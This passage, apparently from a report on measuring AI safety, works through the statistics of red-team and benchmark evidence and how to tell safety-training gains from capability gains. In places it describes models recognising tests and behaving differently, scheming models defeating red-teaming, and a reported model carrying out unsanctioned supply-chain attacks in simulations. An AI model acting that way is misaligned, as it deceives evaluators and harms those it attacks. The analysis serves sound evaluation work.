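| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 138 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1,386 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 13,862 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 138,629 |

An analyst needs about ten times as many prompts to measure a harm that is ten times rarer. A benchmark of a few hundred prompts can therefore give good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

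A single harmful output among the 520 can be evidence that a model is unsafe or that it is safe, depending on how often each kind of model is assumed to produce one. If the rate is 0.1 percent for an unsafe model and 0.05 percent for a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 1.54, which is mild evidence that the model is unsafe. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.15, which is evidence that the model is safe, because an unsafe model would be expected to produce about five harmful outputs.

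A developer can also report an upper limit without choosing two hypotheses. If the true harm rate were 0.57 percent, 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers only 5 percent of the time. A developer who sees no harmful answers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. That limit may be reassuring for rude answers, but not for help with a biological weapon.

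### Attacks that work on every model

The same reasoning applies to skilled attackers. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. A success has a likelihood ratio of q₁/q₀, and a failure has a ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If both chances are 90 percent, both ratios are 1, so neither outcome helps to tell whether the model is safe, though the attack may reveal a flaw worth fixing.

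Kaur's illustrative figures show how much the gap between the two chances matters. If an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failure gives a ratio of 0.11. If it succeeds against 90 and 85 percent, it takes five independent failures to reach a similar ratio, 0.13. An attack success rate alone does not distinguish these cases. A red team can estimate q₁ by running its attack on a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never publish the attack's success rate on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model the team is confident is safe.

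Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* reaches a similar conclusion about scheming models, which deliberately work to undermine safety measures. A hard enough search will probably make any current model misbehave, whether or not it is scheming, so searching harder does not solve the problem. To lower its estimate of the chance that a model is scheming from 20 percent to about 1 percent, a developer would need red-team results that are about 20 times as likely from an honest model as from a schemer. Redwood Research has not measured what ratio is achievable, but thinks a factor of 2 is plausible and a factor of 10 would be very hard to reach.

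### What the calculation assumes

Kaur's formula treats each prompt as an independent trial, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies too. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the likelihood ratio of 0.77 rises to about 0.87. For an adaptive attack, the independent trial is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

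The formula also assumes a fixed judge, because the judge determines what counts as harm. If the judge misses half of all harmful outputs, true rates of 1 and 0.5 percent are measured as 0.5 and 0.25 percent. The ratio for 520 clean prompts then rises from 0.07 to 0.27, which makes the clean result much weaker evidence.

The test prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries, so the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They could still resemble the prompts real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those.

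The calculation can fail completely if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose an unsafe model would produce harm on 1 percent of prompts in use, but recognises half of the test prompts and produces no harm on those. Its harm rate in the test is 0.5 percent, the same as the safe model's, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 however many prompts the analyst adds. If the model recognises 80 percent of the prompts, its harm rate in the test falls to 0.2 percent. It then has a 35 percent chance of passing 520 prompts without a harmful output, compared with 7 percent for the safe model. An analyst who did not know this would take a clean result as strong evidence that the model is safe, when it is evidence that the model is unsafe.

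A model that misbehaves very rarely can pass tests without recognising them. Redwood Research suggests that a developer could probably test a model on 0.1 percent as many inputs as it will receive in use. That would be 10,000 tests for a model that will receive ten million inputs. If the model does something catastrophic once in a million inputs, the tests have about a 1 percent chance of catching it, but about ten catastrophes would be expected in use. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that developers state that clean results from any feasible number of tests cannot establish safety, and that they name the other evidence they rely on.

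## Checking a claim of improved safety, step by step

Suppose a company announces that its new chat model resists attacks better than the last one, and a red team has to check whether safety work produced the improvement. Attacking the new model harder will not settle this, because attacks show how well a model resists but not why. The team also needs a comparison that shows what would have happened without the safety work. The procedure has six steps:

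1. Restate the claim as a property, a comparison and a population of uses.
2. Look up or compute the capability correlation of the test behind the claim.
3. Choose the strongest comparison that the team's access allows.
4. Fix the attacks, the judge and the number of attempts.
5. Test all the models under the same conditions.
6. Word the conclusion so that it goes no further than the comparison does.

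The team should write down its decisions on the first four steps before it sees any results. Otherwise it may unintentionally choose whichever comparison or judge gives the more striking answer.

### Restating the claim

No test can confirm or refute the claim "our safest model yet". A testable version might be "When people use the model as an English-language chatbot, it resists jailbreak prompts more often than it would have with the previous safety training." The property tested is resistance to jailbreak prompts, so the result will not cover honesty or bias. The uses covered are chatbot conversations in English, which excludes agents that can read files or send email. The baseline is the same model with the previous safety training, not the previous model.

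Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. "The model resisted 450 of 500 attempts" is descriptive, because it reports only what happened in the test. "The model would resist about 90 percent of such attempts" is inferential, because it extends to attempts the team did not make. "The model is safer" is evaluative, because it also depends on whether resisting these attempts is a good measure of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial, where even a proven survival advantage does not settle whether a treatment is better, because side effects and cost also matter. A red team can usually check descriptive and inferential claims, but it has to argue for evaluative ones.

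The team should also ask which other safety tests the company ran. If a company runs 20 independent tests on a model that is no safer than the last, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement. A launch post that reports only that test will look convincing.

### What the capability correlation changes

If the test has a high capability correlation, a more capable model would probably have scored higher anyway, so a raw gain is weak evidence that safety work helped. The team should treat an undetermined correlation the same way. If the correlation is strongly negative, more capable models usually do worse on the test, so a raw gain probably understates the effect of the safety work.

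A near-zero correlation with general capability makes a raw gain in the safety score more informative, but it does not prove that safety improved. The correlation describes a whole panel of models, and a gain can still come from the particular base model used. The test may also be too noisy or too easy to measure safety at all, so the team has to run the usual validity checks first.

### Four comparisons, strongest first

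| Comparison | Question it answers | Main weakness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model with old and new safety training | Did the new safety training help? | Misses safety work done during pre-training | The base model and both training recipes, or both finished versions |
| Models matched on capability | Is the new model safer than others that are equally capable? | Close matches are few and differ in other ways | Permission to query each model |
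| Distance from a trend of safety on capability | Is the model safer than its capability would predict? | Individual models scatter widely around the trend | Permission to query many models, and a capability score for each |
| Raw score of the new model against the old | Did the score go up? | Cannot separate safety work from capability | Two published scores, or permission to query both models |

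For the first comparison, the developer makes two copies of the new base model and gives one the old safety training and the other the new. Both copies had the same pre-training, so pre-training cannot explain a difference between them. The developer should still compare their capability scores, because safety training can raise or lower a model's capability.

A developer also has an incentive to do a poor job on the copy with the old training, since a weak result makes the new training look better. One check is to give that copy undisguised harmful requests. If it refuses them less often than the old chat model did, the old training may not have transferred properly, and the developer should try again.

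This comparison can also give a developer too little credit. If the developer removed dangerous material from the pre-training data, both copies benefit, and the gain counts as part of the base model. The team should therefore ask what safety work the developer did before post-training.

Comparing a new model with others of similar capability requires only the ability to query them, but the result can depend on which models are chosen. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, three models have GPQA scores between 49 and 51 percent. Their AgentHarm safety scores are 0.60 for Qwen-2.5-72B, 0.42 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.39 for Llama-3.3-70B. A new model with the same GPQA score and a safety score of 0.50 would look less safe than Qwen-2.5-72B and safer than the other two. The team should set a selection rule in advance, such as using every available model within two points on GPQA, and report the average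 and range of those models' safety scores.

Two models from the same developer can also make a useful match. Llama-3.1-70B and its successor Llama-3.3-70B are the same size and have similar GPQA scores (46.7 and 50.0 percent), but the AgentHarm safety score falls from 0.78 to 0.39. The small difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain this drop. The newer model may refuse less often, or it may use tools better and so complete more of each harmful task. Matching models on a knowledge test does not separate these explanations, so comparisons of agents should also match them on harmless tool tasks.

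Comparing a model with others of similar capability is preferable to comparing it with the trend across models, because matching does not assume that safety rises with capability in a straight line. But if only one close match exists, a trend fitted to 20 models may be more reliable. The most capable model on the market has no match, so the trend has to be extrapolated beyond the models used to fit it.

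### What an outsider can do

People outside the company can make every comparison except the first, and can sometimes make a version of that one too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* was written by five independent researchers who accessed all their models through ordinary programming interfaces, and their largest set had 41 models.

An outside team may not be able to fully control which version of a model answers, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. The team should record the exact version and date, keep the transcripts, and test the old and new models in the same week, before the provider withdraws the old one.

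If the company publishes its base models, outsiders can give the old and new ones the same publicly available safety training. The difference between the results estimates how much resistance came with the new base model, though the company's own training may work better or worse on either base. For a closed model, the team can ask the company whether the two releases share a base model. If they do, the raw comparison between them is much stronger.

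### Fixing the attacks and the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining a threat model before measuring anything. The threat model specifies what counts as a successful attack, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and what the attackers know and can do. The judge is separate from the threat model because it only approximates the definition of success. Even a precise definition can be irrelevant to safety. In their example, a response counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that a judge could apply without error but that has nothing to do with safety.

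Every model compared should face the same attackers, with the same time and number of tries. The attackers should not have practised on only one of the models. Neither the attackers nor the judge should know which model they are dealing with, and the team should label a sample of each model's answers by hand to measure the judge's errors.

Another decision is whether to test the model alone or the product that customers use. A company may add a separate program that blocks dangerous conversations. This can be good safety work, but it would make the product more resistant even if the new safety training had no effect. Testing with the program on and off separates the two effects, though usually only the company can switch it off.

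### A worked audit

In this invented case, a company reports that resistance to attack rose from 80 percent for its old chat model to 90 percent for its new one, and it credits new safety training. The red team asks for a third version, the new base model with the old safety training. It makes 500 attempts on each:

| Version | Attempts resisted | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model, old safety training | 400 of 500 | 80% |
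| New base model, old safety training | 430 of 500 | 86% |
| New base model, new safety training | 450 of 500 | 90% |

Six of the 10 points came with the new base model, and 4 came with the new safety training. Those 4 points represent a drop from 70 successful attacks with the old training to 50 with the new, so the new training stopped about 29 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

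For two resistance rates p₁ and p₂ from separate sets of n₁ and n₂ attempts, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With rates of 0.86 and 0.90 and 500 attempts each, the margin is 4.0 points, so the effect of the safety training could be anywhere from about 0 to 8 points. The same formula gives an interval of 5.6 to 14.4 points for the full 10-point gain. The team can be confident that the new chat model resists these attacks better than the old one, but much less confident that the new safety training helped.

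If the training really adds 4 points, a test of this size has about an even chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 1,030 attempts per version, and more if some attacks are near-copies of each other or several attempts share the same goal.

A cheaper way to gain precision is to send the same fixed attacks to both versions and compare the results attack by attack. Suppose 45 of 500 attacks beat both versions, 25 beat only the version with the old training and 5 beat only the version with the new. The difference is still 20 attacks, or 4 points. If b and c are the numbers of attacks that beat only one version, the margin is now

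margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, so the interval runs from 1.9 to 6.1 and excludes zero. The method works only if the attacks are fixed in advance, because adaptive attackers will not send both versions the same prompts.

The share of the improvement that comes from the safety training, rather than the base model, can depend on which base model is used to measure it. Suppose the company also gives the new safety training to the old base model, and this version resists 88 percent of attempts. The training then adds 8 points on the old base model but only 4 on the new one, perhaps because the new base model already resists many of the attacks that the training was meant to stop. The 4-point gain is the relevant figure for a claim about the product on sale. Someone deciding whether to use the training on another model would want to see both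 figures.

### The same audit by the trend method

An outside team cannot create the version that scored 86 percent, but it can test the two chat models and 20 others from different developers. Suppose those 20 have an average capability score of 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and that the best-fit line through their results is

predicted resistance = 73 + 4 × capability score

The correlation in this invented panel is 0.85. Published studies have found much weaker correlations for resistance to attack, but a strong one makes the method easier to follow.

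| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Predicted resistance | 77% | 85% | +8 points |
| Observed resistance | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Distance above the trend | 3 points | 5 points | +2 points |

By this method, the new safety work accounts for 2 of the 5 points, because the old model was already 3 points above the trend.

The estimate is also less certain than the one from inside the company. If models typically fall about 5 points from the line, random variation in the attempts and uncertainty about the slope give an interval of about −3 to 7 points. Even this interval is too narrow, because it leaves out how far each of the two models deviates from the line. A single model with a capability score of 3 could be expected to resist anywhere from 74 to 96 percent of attempts, so a score of 90 is within the expected range.

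The methods give 4 points and 2 points, and both could be right. Other developers have probably improved their safety training while making their models more capable, which makes the trend steeper. In that case, the trend method measures whether the company improved faster than its competitors usually do, which may not happen even if its new training works. The comparison on one base model measures whether the new training worked.

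The line can also underestimate how much of the gain came with the new base model. Suppose resistance hardly follows capability across the panel, and the line rises by only half a point for each unit of capability. The predicted gain is then 1 point, which leaves 9 for the safety work, although the company's internal test showed that 6 of the 10 points came with the base model. Even when the correlation with capability is low, a new base model can raise the score for other reasons. The company might have filtered its pre-training data, or the attackers might have developed their prompts on the old model, so that the prompts worked less well on any new one.

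A straight line also fails near the top of the scale, where this one predicts 101 percent resistance for a capability score of 7. If the new model is much more capable than the rest of the panel, the team should fit a curve that levels off, or report that the trend method is unreliable for this model.

### Why a norm of use is not enough

BBQ, the test of social bias, suggests that explaining how to use a benchmark does not work well to prevent misleading comparisons. Its makers included answerable questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported the results on those questions as a safety result. Ren and colleagues, who describe the case, observe that little happens to developers who ignore a safety benchmark's stated purpose.

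A red team could have caught this at the first step by restating the property precisely. The property is choosing the right person when the text makes clear who it is. That is mostly reading comprehension, and a model can do it well while still relying on stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open. The second step would have confirmed the problem, since these questions have a capability correlation of 0.77, close to that of an ordinary capability test.

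Another possible norm is to compare safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues note that this is common in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. They expect the norm to break down if a metric closely tracks capability and becomes popular, because researchers can then easily raise their scores by using a better model. They conclude that developers should avoid such benchmarks altogether.

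That advice makes sense for scores in launch posts, where readers see only the totals. It is stricter than necessary for a red team that can test two versions of one base model. If both versions are equally capable, even a benchmark that closely tracks capability can show the effect of safety training. But the result can later appear in a table beside other companies' models, with no mention that the two versions were equally capable.

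### Two comparisons from 2026 system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that an automated attacker's success rate on coding scenarios fell from 7.03 percent against Opus 4.8 to 0.56 percent against Opus 5. This is a raw comparison of two models, which are too few to calculate a correlation with capability, so it does not show how much of the drop came with greater capability.

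The relation Panfilov and colleagues found between capability and attack success allows a rough check. If capability alone had caused the drop in attack success, it would have had to increase by the equivalent of a rise from 80 to about 95 percent on MMLU-Pro. That would be a very large step between two successive models, so capability probably does not explain the whole drop. However, the relation comes from other attackers and tasks, and the attacker's practice on earlier models may also explain part of the drop.

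The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 6.7 points higher than Opus 5 on refusing malicious coding requests. This is also a raw comparison, so the difference could reflect changes in the base model, in safety training, or in both. Two scores are also too few to estimate how closely the benchmark correlates with general capability.

Developers can make the stronger comparison. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, every version started from Claude Sonnet 4 and only the additional training differed, so the researchers could attribute differences in misconduct to the training. A system card could include one such result for each major safety claim, though this would require training and testing an extra version.

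### A reporting template

*Safety, or Just Capability?* recommends publishing a safety score together with what it measures, the method used to calculate it and the models tested. Ren and colleagues want the capability correlation reported for every new safety benchmark. A claim of improvement also needs the comparison and its margin of error, which are often missing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that the benchmarks it reviewed typically give single figures without confidence intervals.

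The following template fits on a page. The entries come from the invented audit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | New safety training makes the chatbot more resistant to jailbreak prompts in English |
| Models | Old chat model, new chat model, and new base model with old safety training, with exact versions and test dates |
| Capability correlation | 0.85 across 20 chat models (95% interval 0.65 to 0.94) |
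| Comparison | Same base model with old and new safety training |
| Attacks | 500 attempts per version, one try each, with prompts developed on none of the versions |
| Judge | A language model, with its error rates on hand-labelled answers from each version |
| Result | 86% and 90% resistance, a difference of 4 points (95% interval 0 to 8) |
| Side effects | Change in capability score and in refusals of harmless requests |
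| Other safety tests run | All of them, including those that showed no improvement |
| Not covered | Agents, other languages, attackers who adapt to the model |

The conclusion should follow from the entries. For this audit, it could read: "The new chat model resisted 90 percent of the attempts, compared with 80 percent for the old one. About 6 points of the 10-point improvement came with the new base model. We estimate that the new safety training added 4 points, but it may have added nothing." If the team had only the two raw scores, it should stop after the first sentence and add that it does not know what caused the improvement.

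*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* advises describing benchmark results as observed frequencies rather than probabilities, because readers may assume that a "probability" also applies outside the test. It also warns that halving a test score for toxic language may not halve the actual harm. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 170 test only risks that their makers already knew about, using triggers chosen in advance. The broadest claim a result can support is therefore often "more resistant to known jailbreak prompts."

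### What outside auditors have to check

Six companies promised outside scrutiny when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
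- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

The auditor's task is to assess the controls. None of the accord's four layers requires anyone to check whether a published gain in safety came from safety work or from a more capable model. An auditor might still look into this if a company uses the same scores to decide whether its controls are good enough.

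The AI labs' deadlines do not add such a check. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

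Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define the qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap matters for safety claims in particular because an auditor who agrees to a narrow scope can issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

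Independent evaluators have proposed stricter terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use evaluators whose pay does not depend on their findings and who keep full editorial control. It also asks evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and what access they had. Readers of a claim of improved safety could then see whether the evaluators were able to test two versions of one base model or only the finished product.

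Some evaluators may soon be able to make that comparison. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can show evaluators some relevant information that it cannot publish, such as details of computing power and training. An evaluator would need these details to find out what changed between two models. The evaluator would still have to ask for a version of the new base model with the old safety training, and the company would have to make one.

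## What is lost by preferring low-correlation benchmarks

Ren and colleagues prefer low correlations with capability, both when deciding which benchmarks developers may cite as evidence of safety progress and when deciding which problems safety researchers should work on. That preference is often right for choosing research projects, but a developer who ran only low-correlation benchmarks would miss a lot.

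### The argument from scale

The argument starts from what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the bitter lesson. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, AI methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods designed to get the most out of a fixed amount. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to look past current models to the problems that will persist or get worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that if AI systems automate AI research, developers may have little computing power for safety, and should not use it to make models more intelligent.

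Suppose that two problems each affect 20 percent of conversations. Each new generation of models halves the first problem without any safety work but leaves the second unchanged. A research team can halve either one, starting now, but has time for only one project:

| | Problem that scale reduces | Problem that scale leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | 20% falls to 10% | 20% falls to 10% |
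| Next generation | 10% falls to 5% | 20% falls to 10% |
| Generation after that | 5% falls to 2.5% | 20% falls to 10% |
| Total reduction | 17.5 points | 30 points |

The second project prevents more failures. But if failures of the first kind do twice as much harm, the first project prevents slightly more harm, 35 to 30. We can therefore use the argument from scale to choose between problems of similar severity, but a serious problem may be worth working on even if it will shrink by itself in a few years.

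Recent tests of safeguards support the argument. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares four leading models under identical conditions. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Every weakness they found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence, so ordinary safety work could probably have protected the two weaker models where scale had not.

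### A safer model and the credit for it

A property can matter a great deal and still improve with capability. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI models' medical advice on 100 cases that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the model, following its advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases.

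More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, in which the model left out something the patient needed. A model that knows more medicine will probably leave out less, so scores may well rise with capability. Patients benefit from fewer omissions whether or not scores track capability. A hospital that ignored the benchmark because of this correlation would lose the information it most needs. A test of medical knowledge could not replace it because, as Wu and colleagues point out, models have saturated the traditional knowledge tests but can still give dangerous advice.

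*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* suggests splitting a property that partly tracks capability and testing the part that doesn't, such as honesty rather than truthfulness. This works when the harm comes from dishonesty. But in medicine, a model's ignorance can be the hazard, and a benchmark that excluded the effect of ignorance would miss much of the danger to patients.

"Is the model safer?" and "Did safety work make it safer?" are different questions, and people who use safety scores often need an answer to only one of them:

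| Who uses the score | What they want to know | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital choosing a model | Is this model safer than the others? | Rates of harmful advice on cases like its own |
| A regulator reviewing a release | Is the model safe enough? | Estimates of harm in use, including misuse |
| An auditor checking a claim about new safety training | Did safety work make the model safer? | The same base model with the old and new training |
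| A funder choosing between projects | Will safety work achieve more than scale alone? | Capability correlations, and the severity of each problem |

The hospital and the regulator don't need a capability correlation, and neither does the auditor if the company provides both versions of the model. The funder needs one most, because nobody can yet compare future models with and without the proposed work.

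Readers use some benchmark scores to answer different questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies, includes results from several safety benchmarks among its indicators of current harms. Someone choosing a chatbot can reasonably use those results regardless of what produced them, but anyone who wants to reward companies for their safety efforts should first ask how much of each result came from capability.

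### When a safety method succeeds

Ren and colleagues want safety methods to raise capability correlations, so a method that works and spreads can make its own benchmark look like a capability test. In this invented example, six models, in order of capability, take a test of resistance to manipulation. Their developers then all adopt a new training method, which helps the stronger models more:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 | Capability correlation |
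|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 52 | 61 | 48 | 57 | 50 | 59 | 0.03 |
| After | 57 | 69 | 70 | 80 | 84 | 94 | 1.00 |

Every model improved, by 21 points on average, but an analyst who applied the 0.40 cut-off afterwards would reject the test. If the method had raised every model's score by exactly 21 points, the correlation would have stayed at 0.03. A funder who judged methods only by whether they raised the correlation would miss this equally large improvement. Ren and colleagues avoid this mistake by also counting score improvements.

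Ren and colleagues recommend moving research effort elsewhere once a benchmark has become highly correlated with general capability. In the conference version, they give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made larger models less toxic, which pre-training and simpler instruction training had struggled to do. They warn that raising correlations "should not be taken too far", because past some threshold more work is unnecessary. They add that a high correlation does not always mean that scale will solve the problem completely, and that safety work should continue where it won't. They do not specify the threshold, so a funder has to look at the scores too. In the example, M1 still fails 43 percent of the time even though the correlation is perfect.

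Moving researchers to another problem does not require dropping the test. The correlation is high only because developers use the method, and one of them might later abandon it to save money or add a training stage that undoes its effect. Newer models do sometimes behave worse. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the target relies on.)

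Software teams already have a use for tests that their product passes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that tests with high pass rates "graduate" to a regression suite, which a team runs continuously. The suite's pass rate should stay close to 100 percent, and a drop means something has broken.

Such an alarm can work with only 200 safety questions. Suppose a model normally passes 99 percent of them, and the team investigates whenever it fails six or more. If the pass rate has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is less than 2 percent. If the true pass rate has fallen to 95 percent, the team has about a 94 percent chance of noticing. The benchmark's correlation with capability does not matter for this use, because the team compares the model only with its own past results.

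### Forecasting with strong correlations

A strongly negative correlation makes a benchmark useful for predicting when a danger will arrive. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the skills models would need to copy themselves across the internet, such as obtaining computing power and passing identity checks at financial services. On 11 tests of these skills, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The tasks are simplified, so the results do not show that either model could replicate in the real world, but tracking them gave developers time to prepare.

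*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* applies the same approach to several dangers. It reports that models released over the preceding year set record highs on its risk indices for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The highest biological index rose by 38 percent.

Forecasting a benchmark score requires knowing how much it rises with capability, as well as how closely the two are correlated. Suppose that a model's score on a hazardous task rises by 2 points for each point on a capability index, and that a company has promised to strengthen security when a model scores 80. If its current model scores 60, the next model will probably reach the threshold if it gains 10 points on the index. The company should have the new security ready before it trains that model.

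Forecasts based on capability alone can miss the effects of changes in training. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models were more persuasive even when all models had the same post-training. But training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than increasing its size, and smaller models trained this way could match larger ones. A forecast based on capability alone would have underestimated how persuasive these smaller models were.

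High positive correlations are also useful, because they suggest early on which problems scale may fix. A company that sees reading errors fall steadily with each model generation might rely on human reviewers to catch them for a year instead of starting a long research project. It should still check how many errors remain, because the correlation does not show whether the next model will be good enough.

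### The pull towards easy targets

If funders and conferences reward low correlations, benchmark makers will look for properties and formats that produce them. Refusals are a convenient choice, because even a weak model can refuse. Scalable oversight is much harder to separate from capability, as the results for GPQA and QuALITY showed. That difficulty is a good reason to build better oversight benchmarks, but a researcher under pressure to publish might write another refusal test instead.

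The format of a test can also affect its correlations. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models better than a shared subject did. The use of a language model as judge was an especially strong predictor. A multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests that had free-form answers.

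Most of the capability tests in Ren and colleagues' composite have fixed answers. A benchmark maker could therefore probably lower a safety test's correlation with capability by asking for open-ended answers and having a language model grade them. Open-ended answers may be more realistic, but the lower correlation would not show that the test measured safety any better. One precaution is to test the same property in both formats and report both correlations.

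However, preferring low-correlation benchmarks can also correct poor reporting practices. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet companies often report no other bias result when they release a model. Rewarding low correlations would push them to add a better measure.

### The cost of large panels

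Measuring the correlation between two benchmarks precisely takes many models. Zhu calculates that bringing the standard error below about 0.1 requires more than a hundred models with results on both. Even a leaderboard with 548 model configurations had only 112 to 121 results for each of three newer tests of practical work, and 26 for one test of agents.

Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on H200 AI chips, even though they used at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark. To keep costs down, they also left out tasks that take more than one exchange with the model and benchmarks that need human graders. Even this large study therefore excluded tests of agents and attacks by expert red teams, which cost far more to repeat on a hundred models. If funders insist on a precisely measured low correlation, they will favour short automated tests over agent tests and red teaming.

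Sharing results reduces the cost. Desai and colleagues have published every model's score on every question, so the maker of a new benchmark can run some of the same models only on the new test and compare the results with the published ones. This becomes harder as companies withdraw old models, and old models may not represent new ones. For an expensive test, it is often better to spend the money on testing two versions of one base model. This can show whether safety work helped, and it doesn't require a panel of models.

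### Can arguments predict correlations?

Ren and colleagues claim that intuitive arguments are a poor guide to how safety benchmarks correlate with capability. For several research areas, they give plausible arguments on both sides. On robustness, one could argue that intelligence alone will not protect a model from deceptive inputs, since optical illusions fool intelligent people, or that a superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks. In their data, scores on altered text rose with capability while resistance to jailbreaks fell, and neither argument gives a reason to expect both results.

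This supports Ren and colleagues' advice to measure correlations, but it is weak evidence that arguments are generally useless. They wrote out the arguments themselves and report no predictions that anyone made before seeing the data, so there is no success rate to compare with chance. Some arguments also clearly work. Ren and colleagues skip the debate about hazardous knowledge because a test that penalises such knowledge "obviously" has a negative correlation with capability. Algebra explains why the Brier score follows accuracy. Both arguments depend on how the test is scored, which seems a better guide to the correlation than the name of the research area.

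Other arguments concern situations the benchmarks do not cover. For example, a system might keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but pursue the wrong goal. A high correlation on MT-Bench, which grades ordinary conversation, does not rule this out. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if such cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. Their broader conclusion, that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to research, therefore goes beyond their evidence. The conference version of their paper omits this claim from its conclusions.

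In a fairer test, researchers would see the questions and scoring rules of twenty or more new benchmarks and predict each correlation before anyone measured it. If they were accurate, benchmark makers could use such predictions to screen early designs and keep the large panels for doubtful cases.

### Composing a suite

A developer needs several kinds of test, because no single kind serves every decision:

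| Kind of test | Decision it informs | Capability correlation | Label for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the intended use, such as bad medical advice | Whether to use or release the model | Any | "Outcome: may improve with capability" |
| A safety property that scale does not improve | Which research to fund, and which methods work | Low, with evidence of validity | "Safety progress: compare on one base model" |
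| Dangerous abilities | When to strengthen safeguards | Usually strongly negative | "Warning: no credit for a low-capability model" |
| Problems already solved | Whether to stop a release and investigate | Any | "Regression: a pass is expected" |
| Excessive refusal and ordinary usefulness | Whether a safety gain costs users too much | Any | "Side effects: read beside the safety scores" |

The last row guards against blanket refusal. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher scores on refusal tests tended to score lower on tests of excessive refusal. Anthropic similarly advises testing agents both in cases where a behaviour should occur and in cases where it shouldn't.

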